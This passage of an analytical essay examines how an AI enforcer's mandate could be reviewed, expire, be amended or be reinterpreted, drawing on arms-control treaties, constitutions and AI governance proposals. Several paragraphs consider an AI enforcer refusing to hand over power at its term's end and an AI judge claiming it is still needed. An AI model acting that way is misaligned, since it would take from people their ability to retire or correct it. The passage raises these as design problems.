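A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

τ = (3K / (2c r^2))^(1/3)

If technology moves eight times as fast, r^2 is 64 times as large and the best interval is a quarter as long, because the cube root of 64 is 4. The table uses invented units. A review uses 18 units, and a stale rule loses 1 unit a year after one year of slow drift, 4 after two and 9 after three.

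| Time between reviews | Yearly cost with slow drift | Yearly cost with drift eight times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 24 | 36 |
| 3 years | 9 | 198 |
| 6 years | 15 | 771 |

The best interval between reviews is three years when drift is slow and nine months when it is fast. If drift were fast, reviewers who kept to the three-year schedule would incur losses more than five times as large as necessary.

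The same approach applies to training compute if drift is measured by the factor by which the technology multiplies. Progress of 1.2-fold a year compounds to 4.3-fold over eight years, so a limit drifts as far in one year at 4.3-fold as in eight years at 1.2-fold. A research ban that slowed progress that much would let reviewers meet a quarter as often.

The best interval is only moderately sensitive to the rate of progress. If negotiators chose three years on the assumption that training methods improve threefold a year, and the true figure was tenfold, the best interval would have been about 22 months. Erring on the short side is also safer. In the slow column, doubling the interval to six years raises the cost from 9 to 15, while halving it to 18 months raises the cost to less than 13.

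The assumption that losses grow smoothly is weak when the danger is a catastrophe. In that case, the interval between reviews has to be shorter than the time the safety margin lasts, whatever a review costs. If technology improves tenfold each year, for example, a hundredfold margin is gone after two years.

Governments may not be able to update the rules every 22 months. They needed nearly 20 months (600 days) to add Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list. At that pace, they would barely finish one round before starting the next. This is a reason to leave routine updates to a technical body between reviews and keep the scheduled meetings for larger questions.

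### People who have already paid to comply

The formula leaves out what a change costs the people who obeyed the old rule. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that their spending is a reason to change rules less often than new technology alone would justify. He imagines a factory that installed a smoke scrubber that met the rules five years ago, when today's better and cheaper model wasn't available. A new factory should buy the new model, but the old factory would pay full price for a small improvement, because its scrubber already removes much of the smoke.

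In one of his numerical examples, a safety device has cut the risk of a $700,000 accident to 7%, which makes the expected harm $49,000. A new device costs $20,000 and would cut the risk to 5%. The expected harm would fall to $35,000, but adding the device's price would bring the total to $55,000, so it is better to keep the old one. The answer can change if the accident turns out to be worse than people thought. For a $900,000 accident, a $22,000 device that cuts the risk to 4% brings the total down from $63,000 to $58,000.

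This argument applies only to precautions that last. Having inspected a tank on last year's schedule, for example, is no reason to keep that schedule. By this reasoning, a treaty could revise its limit on future training runs more freely than its cap on chip clusters that people already own, although companies also build data centres with the training-run limit in mind.

Shavell's argument is about changing a rule. Reviewing one costs factory owners nothing, so reviewers could meet often and still leave the rule alone until it was outdated enough to justify the disruption of changing it.

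Another solution is grandfathering, which exempts investments made under the old rule. Old factories can keep their existing equipment, for example, while new ones must install the new scrubber. Shavell thinks this is often right, but warns that firms may enter an industry early just to qualify, or avoid useful renovations that would end their exemption. American power plants built before 1970 were exempt from the stricter standards for later plants, and many were still running almost four decades later and producing most of the industry's air pollution.

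Exemptions for existing equipment seem much worse for a backstop enforcer than for a pollution regulator. If a treaty halved the cap on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100 chips to eight but exempted existing clusters, anybody planning a forbidden project would buy sixteen chips before the review. While an old power plant adds only a little pollution, a single exempt cluster might be enough to train the model the treaty is meant to prevent.

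Shavell's arithmetic leads to the same answer. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion (an invented figure), giving up that equipment is worthwhile even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by only one in four billion. The owner would not lose the full price, because the chips could be moved to a monitored facility or sold to a buyer there. The treaty's members would be safer compensating owners than exempting them, and compensation would probably be cheap by comparison.

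### A date for the enforcer itself

Rules can expire while the enforcer continues with new ones, but some designers want the enforcer to end too. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children until they grow up and then leaves. He thinks permanently restricting new technology would be undesirable. His AI Nanny would also limit its own intelligence, a sacrifice he accepts because it is temporary. To keep both restrictions temporary, its mandate requires it to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

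Goertzel calls the 200 years a somewhat arbitrary number and says he has no idea what happens afterwards, because the time is meant for working that out. The number is fine as a placeholder, but a real mandate would need a better reason for its expiry date. Two centuries is more than ten of Jefferson's nineteen-year terms. Unless medicine improved as much as Goertzel hopes, nobody who agreed to the Nanny would live to see whether it gave up control.

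Goertzel's list of goals does not require the Nanny's more intelligent successor to be trustworthy. The Nanny is also supposed to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and a more intelligent AI is the most obvious one. Somebody would have to build the successor under the Nanny's supervision and then persuade the Nanny to make an exception for it.

Forethought suggests that its nightwatchmen, which would police every settled star system, could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable system, and ideally not until the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. If somebody then found a way to destroy everything within reach, the destruction could not spread beyond their own galaxy. Forethought adds that most lives might be lived after that point, so even very intrusive surveillance before then would affect only a small fraction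 of them.

As an expiry condition, this has the advantage that astronomers could measure it and nobody could bring it forward by lobbying. But it would remove only one danger. Forethought acknowledges that it would not prevent a civilisation from creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and anyone who wanted to do that could wait until the condition was met. Star systems within the same galaxy would also still be able to reach each other, so switching off every nightwatchman would bring back the local aggression they were there to stop.

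### Ending on a condition

MIRI's draft treaty is also meant to last until a condition is met, namely that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest what this might involve: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build advanced AI. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues also quote a 2025 public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and strong public support.

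Scher and colleagues would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten than for a short one that leaders must extend, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk a great deal but might not be enough. This is an argument for a review clause rather than a fixed term, and it fits their belief that ending the halt too early could kill everyone.

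A condition avoids the arbitrariness of a date, but someone has to judge whether it has been met. The treaty's entry conditions are bright-line rules, stated as numbers of operations and chips, but its exit conditions are a standard, with words such as "strong" and "established". Scher and colleagues' list of exit conditions does not name anyone to certify that they have been met. If the decision fell to the Executive Council, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place on its own, perhaps because it was behind in AI and did not want the race to restart.

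Other possible judges may be biased. Alignment researchers understand the question best, but many of them work for companies that would profit from a favourable answer. An independent panel would still depend on whoever appointed it. If the enforcer is itself an AI, it may know more than any of them, but it may also have an interest in saying that people still need it.

The evidence would also be indirect, because under the ban researchers could only test alignment methods on models well short of superintelligence, and good results there might not carry over. Any certifier would have to extrapolate, and a cautious one might never certify anything. The condition would then make the ban permanent without anyone having decided that it should be.

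A scheduled review could limit that danger without ending the ban by accident. For example, a panel chosen partly by each side could publish a report every three years on which conditions remained unmet and what evidence would satisfy the panel. The ban would continue if the panel was unconvinced, but governments could no longer avoid the question. If the panel certified that the conditions were met, this might trigger a vote instead of ending the ban directly, so that nobody could end it just by winning over the panel.

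### Waiting for the date

The main objection to a fixed end date is that people can plan for it. If an enforcer will stop work on 1 January 2050, a government that wants a forbidden weapon can spend the 2040s preparing to build it. Madison made a similar point about property. He expected it to lose more of its value as the laws protecting it neared expiry, and the shrewdest people to benefit. Gersen adds that people may put off expensive compliance if they expect a law to lapse. Fagan and Khan model a protective law in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* and find that its announced start date also affects how much people invest beforehand.

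Waiting for a ban to expire would work unusually well for training compute. Suppose the ban in MIRI's draft treaty lapsed after ten years. If researchers had made training three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve as much as a run nearly 60,000 times larger would have when the treaty began. If the research ban had held progress to 1.2-fold a year, the factor would be about six. Companies would also have the hardware ready. A company lawfully using 100,000 H100s to answer users' questions could switch them to training and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days.

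New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so both knew five years ahead that it would end in February 2026. They did not agree on a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, and little agreement about what a new treaty should contain.

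When those six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that such talks take a long time and had still not begun. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) in Russian state media, but an agreement of that kind does not cap any country's warheads.

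This is poor support for Hamilton's hope that a deadline makes people deliberate. It fits the point about defaults much better. Once the treaty had no extensions left, Washington could end the limits by doing nothing. Under a treaty that continued by default, it would have had to withdraw openly. (Even that would not have solved everything, as Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits.)

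The evidence that either side was preparing and waiting for the treaty to lapse is weaker. Both lawfully kept warheads in storage, which the treaty's cap on deployed weapons did not cover, so each could exceed the cap soon after it lapsed. But a government waiting to do so would be unlikely to offer to keep the limits, unless it expected to do badly in an arms race. New missiles and submarines also take years to build, which gives rivals time to notice and respond, whereas a training run would give them days or weeks.

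The Iran deal was to limit the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years, and how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep for fifteen. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and uranium from the mines for twenty-five. Critics said that Iran could comply, wait for the limits to expire, and then lawfully build an enrichment industry large enough to produce material for a bomb very quickly.

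Nobody found out whether Iran would have done so. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, citing the expiry dates among his reasons, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The dates therefore weakened the deal long before they arrived, because one side believed the other only had to wait. But Iran would probably never have accepted permanent limits, so the alternative may have been no deal.

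The snapback clause had an end date too, 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone it if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. When the offer failed to produce an agreement, they used the clause seven weeks before it expired, and the sanctions returned in late September. They had other grounds for acting, but holders of a power that is about to expire have a reason to use it while they still can. An enforcer in its last year might attack a suspicious laboratory that it would otherwise have watched, because it could not attack later.

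Designers can soften the effect of a final date. They could let monitoring outlast the limits, as in the Iran deal, so that rivals could at least see what everyone did after the limits ended. They could also renew a ten-year mandate every year, so that a refusal to renew would give everyone at least nine years' notice. That would leave time to negotiate a replacement, but people living under an oppressive enforcer would have to endure it for those nine years.

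### An enforcer has to give up its power

A law lapses when courts and officials stop applying it, but when an enforcer's mandate expires, someone also has to switch off or hand over its weapons, surveillance and perhaps robots. The enforcer is designed so that nobody is strong enough to force it to comply. Congress can withhold the army's pay, but cutting off the night-watchman ASI's budget would achieve little if it earned its own income, which it might.

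A treaty body is easier to end because it relies on its members for its force. If the United States and China stop supplying money, inspectors and missiles, MIRI's technical body can't continue. But the members would keep their weapons and the intelligence they have gathered, and they could go on threatening other countries after the treaty that restrained them had ended.

Whether an AI enforcer stops when its term ends depends on whether its makers succeeded in giving it the goal of stopping. That goal competes with its other goals, since a system ordered to prevent catastrophe could conclude, perhaps correctly, that leaving would cause one. If the system improves itself, each new version has to inherit the instruction to leave, even though the instruction may not affect its behaviour for a century. Its makers could rehearse by having it give up one region or one duty for a few years. A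 successful rehearsal would offer some reassurance, but only about how the system behaves when it can still take the power back.

People will also bargain over what comes next long before the enforcer's mandate ends. If nothing replaces the enforcer, the strongest country on the final day may be able to build whatever it forbade and then dominate everyone else. A country that expects to be ahead has no reason to agree to a successor, while one that expects to be behind will want to extend the mandate or break it early. The enforcer's threats also weaken towards the end, since sanctions with six months left to run will not deter a government that has planned for decades.

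Scher and colleagues come closest to an answer, because one of their conditions for lifting the ban is that a globally monitored AI project already exists. That project would still need protection from secret rivals, so somebody would have to keep inspecting data centres and stopping unauthorised training runs. The enforcer would therefore probably continue with a different mandate, and the parties would have to agree on the new text before giving up the old one.

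## Formal amendment: who votes and how many must agree

Adding a limit on inference to MIRI's draft treaty, or giving its enforcers a new mandate after the ban, would require a formal amendment. The founding text has to specify who votes on amendments and how many voters must agree, because rivals are unlikely to settle on a voting rule once they know what they will be voting on.

### What a high threshold prevents

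In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed how many votes a group should require for a decision. When a few votes are enough, the group will often harm members who voted against. Requiring more votes makes this rarer, and under unanimity nobody has to accept a decision they expect to lose from. But agreement then takes longer to reach, and members start holding out for favours once the group can't act without them. Buchanan and Tullock recommend the threshold that minimises the total burden of harmful decisions and bargaining, and expect it to be higher for decisions that could seriously harm the people outvoted.

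Suppose five powers vote on changes to an enforcer's mandate. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a good change and a 20% chance of supporting a bad one, whatever the others do. If all five must agree, a good change has about a one-in-three chance of passing (0.8^5).

| Votes needed out of five | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 5.8% |
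| 4 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

If good and bad proposals are equally common, the best threshold depends on how much worse it is to pass a bad change than to miss a good one. With these invented figures, three votes are best if passing a bad change is up to 4 times as bad, four if it is between 4 and 64 times as bad, and five if it is worse than that.

Drafters might want different voting thresholds for different parts of the mandate. They might set a low threshold for adding intervention triggers, because failing to add one for a new kind of weapon could be as disastrous as adding a mistaken one. They might require unanimity to change who commands the enforcer, because a mistake there could be permanent, while leaving the command alone for a few more years would usually do less harm.

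Real powers don't vote independently. If all five always followed the same leader, a good change would pass 80% of the time even under unanimity. Rivals may instead oppose a proposal because the other side likes it, and then a good change would pass less than 33% of the time under unanimity. A failed proposal can also be reintroduced. With a fresh 33% chance each year, a good change has about a 70% chance of passing within three years. But if training methods improved threefold a year, a compute limit that was right at the first vote would be 27 times too loose by the end of the third year.

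### Who counts as a major power

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would require a consensus of the world's major powers to change the enforcer's duties or retire it. The post advises against naming those powers in the text, because the United States and China might not matter much in 10 or 100 years. It compares naming them to having an old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power today.

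Names written into a treaty can become outdated. The United Nations Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members of the Security Council, although the People's Republic of China took over the first seat in 1971 and Russia the second in 1991. Fixed dates have the same problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so no other country can join that group, however many warheads it builds.

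Without names or dates, though, somebody has to decide who is a major power, and the post doesn't say who. One option is to go by technical ability. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires its outgoing Board of Governors to reserve some seats on the next Board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. In an AI treaty, such a rule would reward countries for advancing in the field the treaty is meant to hold back.

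Population is harder to manipulate. For many decisions by European Union governments, 55% of the countries must agree, and they must represent 65% of the population. Each country's weight changes with its population, without an amendment. But the United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would be very unlikely to accept a rule based purely on population for an enforcer that could defeat its army.

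Votes could instead be weighted by power. The night-watchman post suggests something like this for ambiguities, which the system might settle by working out a fair bargain between the powers, in proportion to their strength. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published as a recommendation, uses the same idea. In it, a training practice becomes illegal everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 that opens AI research to public view and lets each side destroy the other's computing hardware. Two years later, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job. China's regulators see no problem, but America's want a ban. The two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it.

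A critic replied in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that this is not a decision procedure. The critic argues that international agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, but this one mostly gives the stronger side better information. The critic also doubts that any procedure would satisfy both countries, since neither would want to give others the deciding vote.

Suppose the United States and China each have 45% of the votes and all other countries, voting as a bloc, have 10%. Any two of the three make a majority, so the bloc has as much influence on the result as either superpower. Giving the superpowers a larger share wouldn't increase their influence unless one of them got more than half, which the other would never accept.

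One of the scenario's authors answered that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and think even loosely organised bargaining improves on the present situation. That seems reasonable for a deal between states, which can argue about what they agreed and carry on. An AI enforcer needs a clear way to determine whether its orders have changed, and two presidents arguing by phone would not provide one.

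### A vote across galaxies

Forethought's nightwatchmen, which would travel on every probe leaving the solar system, need a much larger electorate. Forethought would have them accept updates from "legitimate authorities", for example when everyone votes to add a new prohibition. It treats who should be included as an important open question. If each digital copy of a person had a vote, anyone with enough computers could win a referendum. Such copies appear in Forethought's example of trade between galaxies, in which a man on Earth gets someone in the Andromeda galaxy to run copies of him.

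Distance also makes amendment difficult. An amendment put to a vote in Andromeda would take at least 7.5 million years, because the proposal from Earth, the returning votes and the announcement of the result would each take about 2.5 million years to arrive. Forethought adds that, as the universe expands, distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive messages from the centre. It does not expect to need updates about newly discovered ways to destroy the universe, because scientists will probably have found them before the probes leave. It would also consider delaying the probes until people had thought carefully about the rules.

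The *AI 2040* supplement on governing space mentions such nightwatchmen in passing. As Forethought describes it, the supplement considers market and democratic mechanisms for deciding which actions are harmful enough to prevent, and discusses how people could choose and revise a universal code. It also acknowledges that advanced ASI might need to think hard about exactly what a ban on torture or slavery covers. If so, the first version of such a ban would probably need amending, which is easiest to do before the voters are millions of light years apart.

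### MIRI's two treaties

MIRI's draft treaty has a predecessor, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with very different amendment rules. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for stopping the development of superintelligence. This earlier draft sets up a Council of fifteen countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries that the other treaty members elect by region. Each country has one vote, and none has a veto.

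Under Article XIV of that text, any member state may propose an amendment. A third of the members must support considering it, and then every member must accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a member rejects it within 90 days.

In the later draft, by Scher and colleagues, only the Executive Council can propose or adopt an amendment. It must send each proposal to all members with an explanation. Other members may send it their own ideas, which it must consider but can reject. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees to it by consensus.

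| Proposal | Who can propose a change | Who must agree | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-watchman post | Not specified | The major powers | Any major power |
| Earlier MIRI treaty | Any member, with a third of members behind it | Every member, though silence may count | Any member |
| Later MIRI draft | The Executive Council | The Executive Council | At first, the United States or China |
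| *AI 2040*, for bans on training methods | Not specified | A majority of nations, weighted by clout | Enough nations to prevent a majority |
| Forethought's universal code | Not specified | "Everyone", in one example | Depends on the majority required |

If 190 countries joined the earlier treaty and each had a 99% chance of letting a good amendment through, it would pass about 15% of the time. Under the later draft, two Council members with an 80% chance each would pass it 64% of the time. Each additional member with the same 80% chance would cut the chance of passage by a fifth, so a Council of five would pass it about 33% of the time.

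Requiring consensus in a small council lets each member block changes that would harm it, but gives countries outside the council no such protection. The United States and China could agree to exempt their own projects and keep the limits for every other country, or to make it easier to attack a third country's data centres. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but the text itself requires only the Council's support.

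Drafters could fix much of this by requiring a majority of the other members as well. If each of those members also had an 80% chance of supporting a good change and a 20% chance of supporting a bad one, and judged independently, a majority of the 188 countries would almost always decide correctly. Good changes would still pass about 64% of the time, while bad changes, which a council of two would pass 4% of the time, would almost never pass. In practice the superpowers would pressure smaller countries, which would weaken the protection, but they would at least have to persuade or threaten about 95 governments.

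### Leaving instead of voting

A country that dislikes a change to an ordinary treaty can often refuse to ratify it, or withdraw. Article XV of the later MIRI draft (Scher et al.) also allows a country to withdraw, on twelve months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". This language comes from older arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause that requires only 90 days' notice.

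But during those twelve months, the departing country must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it can still face military attack if others have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues could not readily find withdrawal terms this strict in earlier treaties. They want strict terms because one departure might restart the race, and because sanctions failed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. They also suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.

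These terms make the voting rule matter more than in an ordinary treaty. Brazil, for example, could not vote against an amendment unless it joined the Council, and leaving the treaty would not free it from the new rule. The United States and China have much more leverage, because the treaty would probably collapse if either left. By threatening to leave, either might get an amendment that it could not win by argument. The draft would also need a rule for what happens to the Council if one of them does leave. If China left and nobody took its seat, the United States would presumably be the only member and could meet a consensus requirement by itself.

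The night-watchman post has no equivalent of withdrawal. A country that opted out would still live under the system, because the system is meant to stop invasions and rival ASIs everywhere.

### Treaties that have never changed their text

The NPT came into force in 1970, and its members have never amended it. An amendment needs a majority of all members, which must include the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's Board. The Board has 35 seats. If 35 countries each had a 95% chance of agreeing, an amendment would pass about one time in six, and then each country would still have to ratify it.

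Scher and colleagues note that the NPT has adapted through conferences, held every five years, at which members review how the treaty is working. Members agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on a plan with 64 actions in 2010. The conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a substantive final document, because these meetings also work by consensus. They therefore share much of the difficulty of formal amendment, which they are supposed to avoid. Members can also easily break the promises they make at them. One of the thirteen steps was to preserve a treaty limiting missile defences, and the United States announced the following year that it was leaving that treaty.

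The most useful update to nuclear inspections came from outside the formal amendment process. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from them. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared material. Each country chooses whether to sign it, so no single country could block it. But a government with something to hide can decline to sign, and inspectors under an AI treaty would most need access to those governments.

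Other treaties have similar records. Scher and colleagues report that governments have never formally amended the Outer Space Treaty, negotiating new treaties instead, and that reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention have produced non-binding confidence-building measures. These cases show that a treaty can survive for decades without amendment, but they are less reassuring about whether its rules keep up with technology, which matters more for an enforcer whose limits could be out of date in two years.

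The later MIRI draft schedules a review conference for all members every three years, though Scher and colleagues think even that may be too slow for AI. The conference can assess how the agreement is working, but only the Council can amend it. The conference might still be worth holding, since the two powers would have to explain to the other members why they had not changed an outdated rule.

### Do flexible constitutions last longer?

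National constitutions supply many more cases than arms treaties. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected more than 900 constitutions going back to 1789 and used survival analysis to estimate how a constitution's design and circumstances affect its lifespan. A constitution has about an even chance of surviving for nineteen years, the term Jefferson proposed. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed and involved more groups in society.

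The likely explanation is that people replace a constitution they cannot amend. The study can't prove this, because countries whose politicians cooperate well may be more likely both to write flexible constitutions and to keep them. Even if the explanation is right, it applies much better to a treaty body than to an AI enforcer. People with a rigid constitution can overthrow it and write another, as the French have done many times, but nobody would be strong enough to overthrow the AI enforcer. A rigid mandate might therefore last for centuries while fitting the world less and less well.

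Ginsburg and Melton later questioned how much the formal rule matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they found that what they call amendment culture predicted the frequency of amendments better than the formal difficulty of amendment did. They measured this culture roughly, by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. American history fits their finding. Under the same voting rule, the United States adopted eleven amendments between 1913 and 1971 and has adopted only one since, which Congress had proposed in 1789.

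If habits of amendment matter this much, a low threshold won't be enough to keep an enforcer's mandate current. A new enforcer would start with no such habit, and the nearest models are arms treaties that governments hardly ever amend. The founders could try to start a better habit by scheduling some small, uncontroversial amendments in the first few years.

The formal rule might also matter more for an AI enforcer than for a country. Politicians who find amendment too hard can pass ordinary laws or hope that judges will interpret the old text broadly. An AI built to accept changes only through a set procedure might leave fewer ways around that procedure.

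### Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen

Some thresholds depend on the direction of the change. The earlier MIRI treaty gives the Director-General the same emergency power over compute limits as the later draft, but a simple majority of the Council can keep a change in force. Exempting a project from the limits, even for medical research, requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, or ten votes out of fifteen.

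However, the higher threshold covers only exemptions. If the Director-General proposes raising the limit itself, a majority of those voting can approve it. If all fifteen countries vote, eight could raise the limit for every developer in the world, but exempting a single hospital would take ten. A one-way rule has to cover every way of loosening the limit, or people will use the easiest one.

Suppose the five powers from earlier follow a consistent one-way rule, under which three votes can add a ban but repealing it takes all five. Each year they vote on whether to adopt each possible ban that is not in force and whether to repeal each one that is. In the long run, a ban that the world needs would be missing 0.03% of the time, compared with 5.8% if three votes were enough for repeal too. But a ban that the world doesn't need would be in force 15% of the time instead of 5.8%.

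That trade is excellent for a ban on engineered pathogens but worse for a broad code. If people proposed a thousand unnecessary bans over the years, about 150 would be in force at any time. Both of Forethought's example updates add something for the nightwatchmen to prevent, and neither removes anything. A code that grows this way could slowly become as broad as Forethought fears.

It can also be hard to tell whether an amendment tightens or loosens the rules. Replacing a compute limit with a limit on perplexity, for example, could stop some models while allowing more capable ones. Letting the enforcer search private homes for chips would tighten the rules for developers but loosen them for the enforcer. A one-way rule written with developers in mind would therefore make it easy to expand the enforcer's powers and hard to take them back. Drafters could make it easy to ban a new technology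 and hard to give the enforcer new powers, but many new bans would be unenforceable without new inspection powers. An amendment that combined a ban with those powers would have to meet the higher threshold.

### Can the amendment rule change itself?

Suppose a mandate says that all five powers must agree to any amendment, and all five then vote to let three of them decide in future. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969) that the old rule cannot justify the new one. The new rule would get its authority from the old rule while contradicting it, and no valid argument has a conclusion that contradicts its premises. Ross concluded that there must be a deeper, unwritten rule telling people to obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor.

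The philosopher Peter Suber disagreed in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). Legislators change amendment rules under those same rules, and courts and citizens accept the changes. Suber argued that this acceptance makes the new rule law, whether or not anyone can deduce it from the old one.

Programmers can avoid the contradiction by giving each rule a date, so that the old one applies until midnight and the new one afterwards. Suber's answer is harder to apply to an AI enforcer. When people dispute whether a constitutional change was valid, the version that officials and the public accept eventually prevails. If the five powers disputed a change to the night watchman's mandate, the AI's own view would prevail, because it could defeat anyone who accepted a different version.

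Letting an amendment rule change itself is also dangerous in practice. If three votes out of five can amend everything, three powers can add the provisions they want and then vote to require unanimity for later changes. The other two would need the agreement of all three to undo it. In New Zealand's parliament, a proposal that a provision should need, say, a 75% vote to change must itself win a 75% vote at the committee stage. An enforcer's founders could adopt the same principle, so that nobody could impose a threshold on others without first meeting it.

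Under the earlier MIRI treaty, every member must accept any amendment, including a fundamental change to the voting procedures. The later draft leaves changes in the governance structure to the Council, so the United States and China could agree to admit India, abolish the review conferences or make their own seats permanent.

To prevent changes like these, founders can make some clauses unamendable. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy or the country's division into states. German lawyers generally think the ban itself cannot be amended either, since otherwise parliament could repeal it first and the principles afterwards. But the constitution also says that it will lapse, and the ban with it, if the German people freely adopt a new one. An AI enforcer's mandate might not allow people to replace it in this way.

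The night-watchman post cites the founders of the United States as an encouraging example because they compromised on the slave trade and on how to represent large and small states. The Constitution protected both compromises from amendment. No amendment before 1808 could let Congress ban the import of slaves, and no amendment may ever take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The first protection expired, and Congress banned the trade from the earliest date it could. The second is still in force, although the largest state had about thirteen times as many people as the smallest in 1790 and almost seventy times as many by 2020.

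To get countries to sign, the founders of an enforcer may also have to make promises such as a permanent veto for each of them. A thirty-year veto might be enough to get the same countries to sign, and it would expire before the list of major powers had changed very much. The best candidate for a permanent clause is one that keeps other choices open, such as a guarantee that the major powers of the day can always agree to retire the enforcer.

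## Changing what a rule means without changing its text

If a mandate is too hard to amend when a new technology arrives, the people who apply it may still be able to reinterpret it. Lawyers sometimes call this informal amendment. The US Supreme Court did this with the Fourth Amendment, which was ratified in 1791 and protects people from unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Court held that tapping a telephone line outside somebody's house was not a search, because nobody had entered the house. In 1967 it held that bugging a public telephone booth was a search, although the amendment's text was the same and no legislature had voted on the change.

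A compute treaty could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft does, but doesn't define "training" precisely. A company runs a lawful model for a year, using 10^25 operations, and the model records everything it learns in a huge file of notes that it consults as it works. By the end of the year it can do things that would normally require a banned training run, although nobody has altered the model itself. The company has obeyed the treaty if "training" means adjusting a model's internal settings, but has exceeded the limit tenfold if it means making a model more capable by any method.

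### Judges who revise old laws

In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi argued that judges were already updating old laws by stretching their words, and should do it openly. The legal scholar Imwinkelried explains that American legislatures could revise their statutes when there were few of them, but there are now far too many. A judge faced with an outdated statute could strain its wording or strike it down on doubtful constitutional grounds. Imwinkelried quotes Calabresi's complaint that "the limits of honest interpretation are too constricting."

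Calabresi wanted judges to have roughly the power over statutes that they have over their own precedents. If a statute no longer fitted the rest of the law, and the legislature would probably not pass it today, a judge could revise it or threaten to do so unless the legislature acted. Legislators who still wanted the statute could pass it again. Neely (1982), in *Obsolete Statutes, Structural Due Process, and the Power of Courts*, calls this a power to demand "a second legislative look". Brown (1983), reviewing Calabresi's book in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, adds that judges are well placed to notice outdated laws because lawsuits tend to expose them.

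The obvious objection is that this shifts power to judges, who would decide which laws had expired and when. Elected legislators would then have to pass a law again to keep it.

A judge's reinterpretation of a rule may be tolerable in an ordinary legislature, where a majority can overrule the judge. It is much harder to accept under a treaty between two powers that must both agree to any change, because a ruling stands as long as one of them supports it. If a judge ruled that "training" included taking notes, and China liked the ruling, the United States could not reverse it. So when a mandate is hard to amend, reinterpretation is more tempting and a bad reinterpretation is harder to undo.

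### The treaty that lasers might have escaped

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it. Their negotiators knew that the technology would change, and three passages in particular bore on this:

- Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
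- Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that were mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space.
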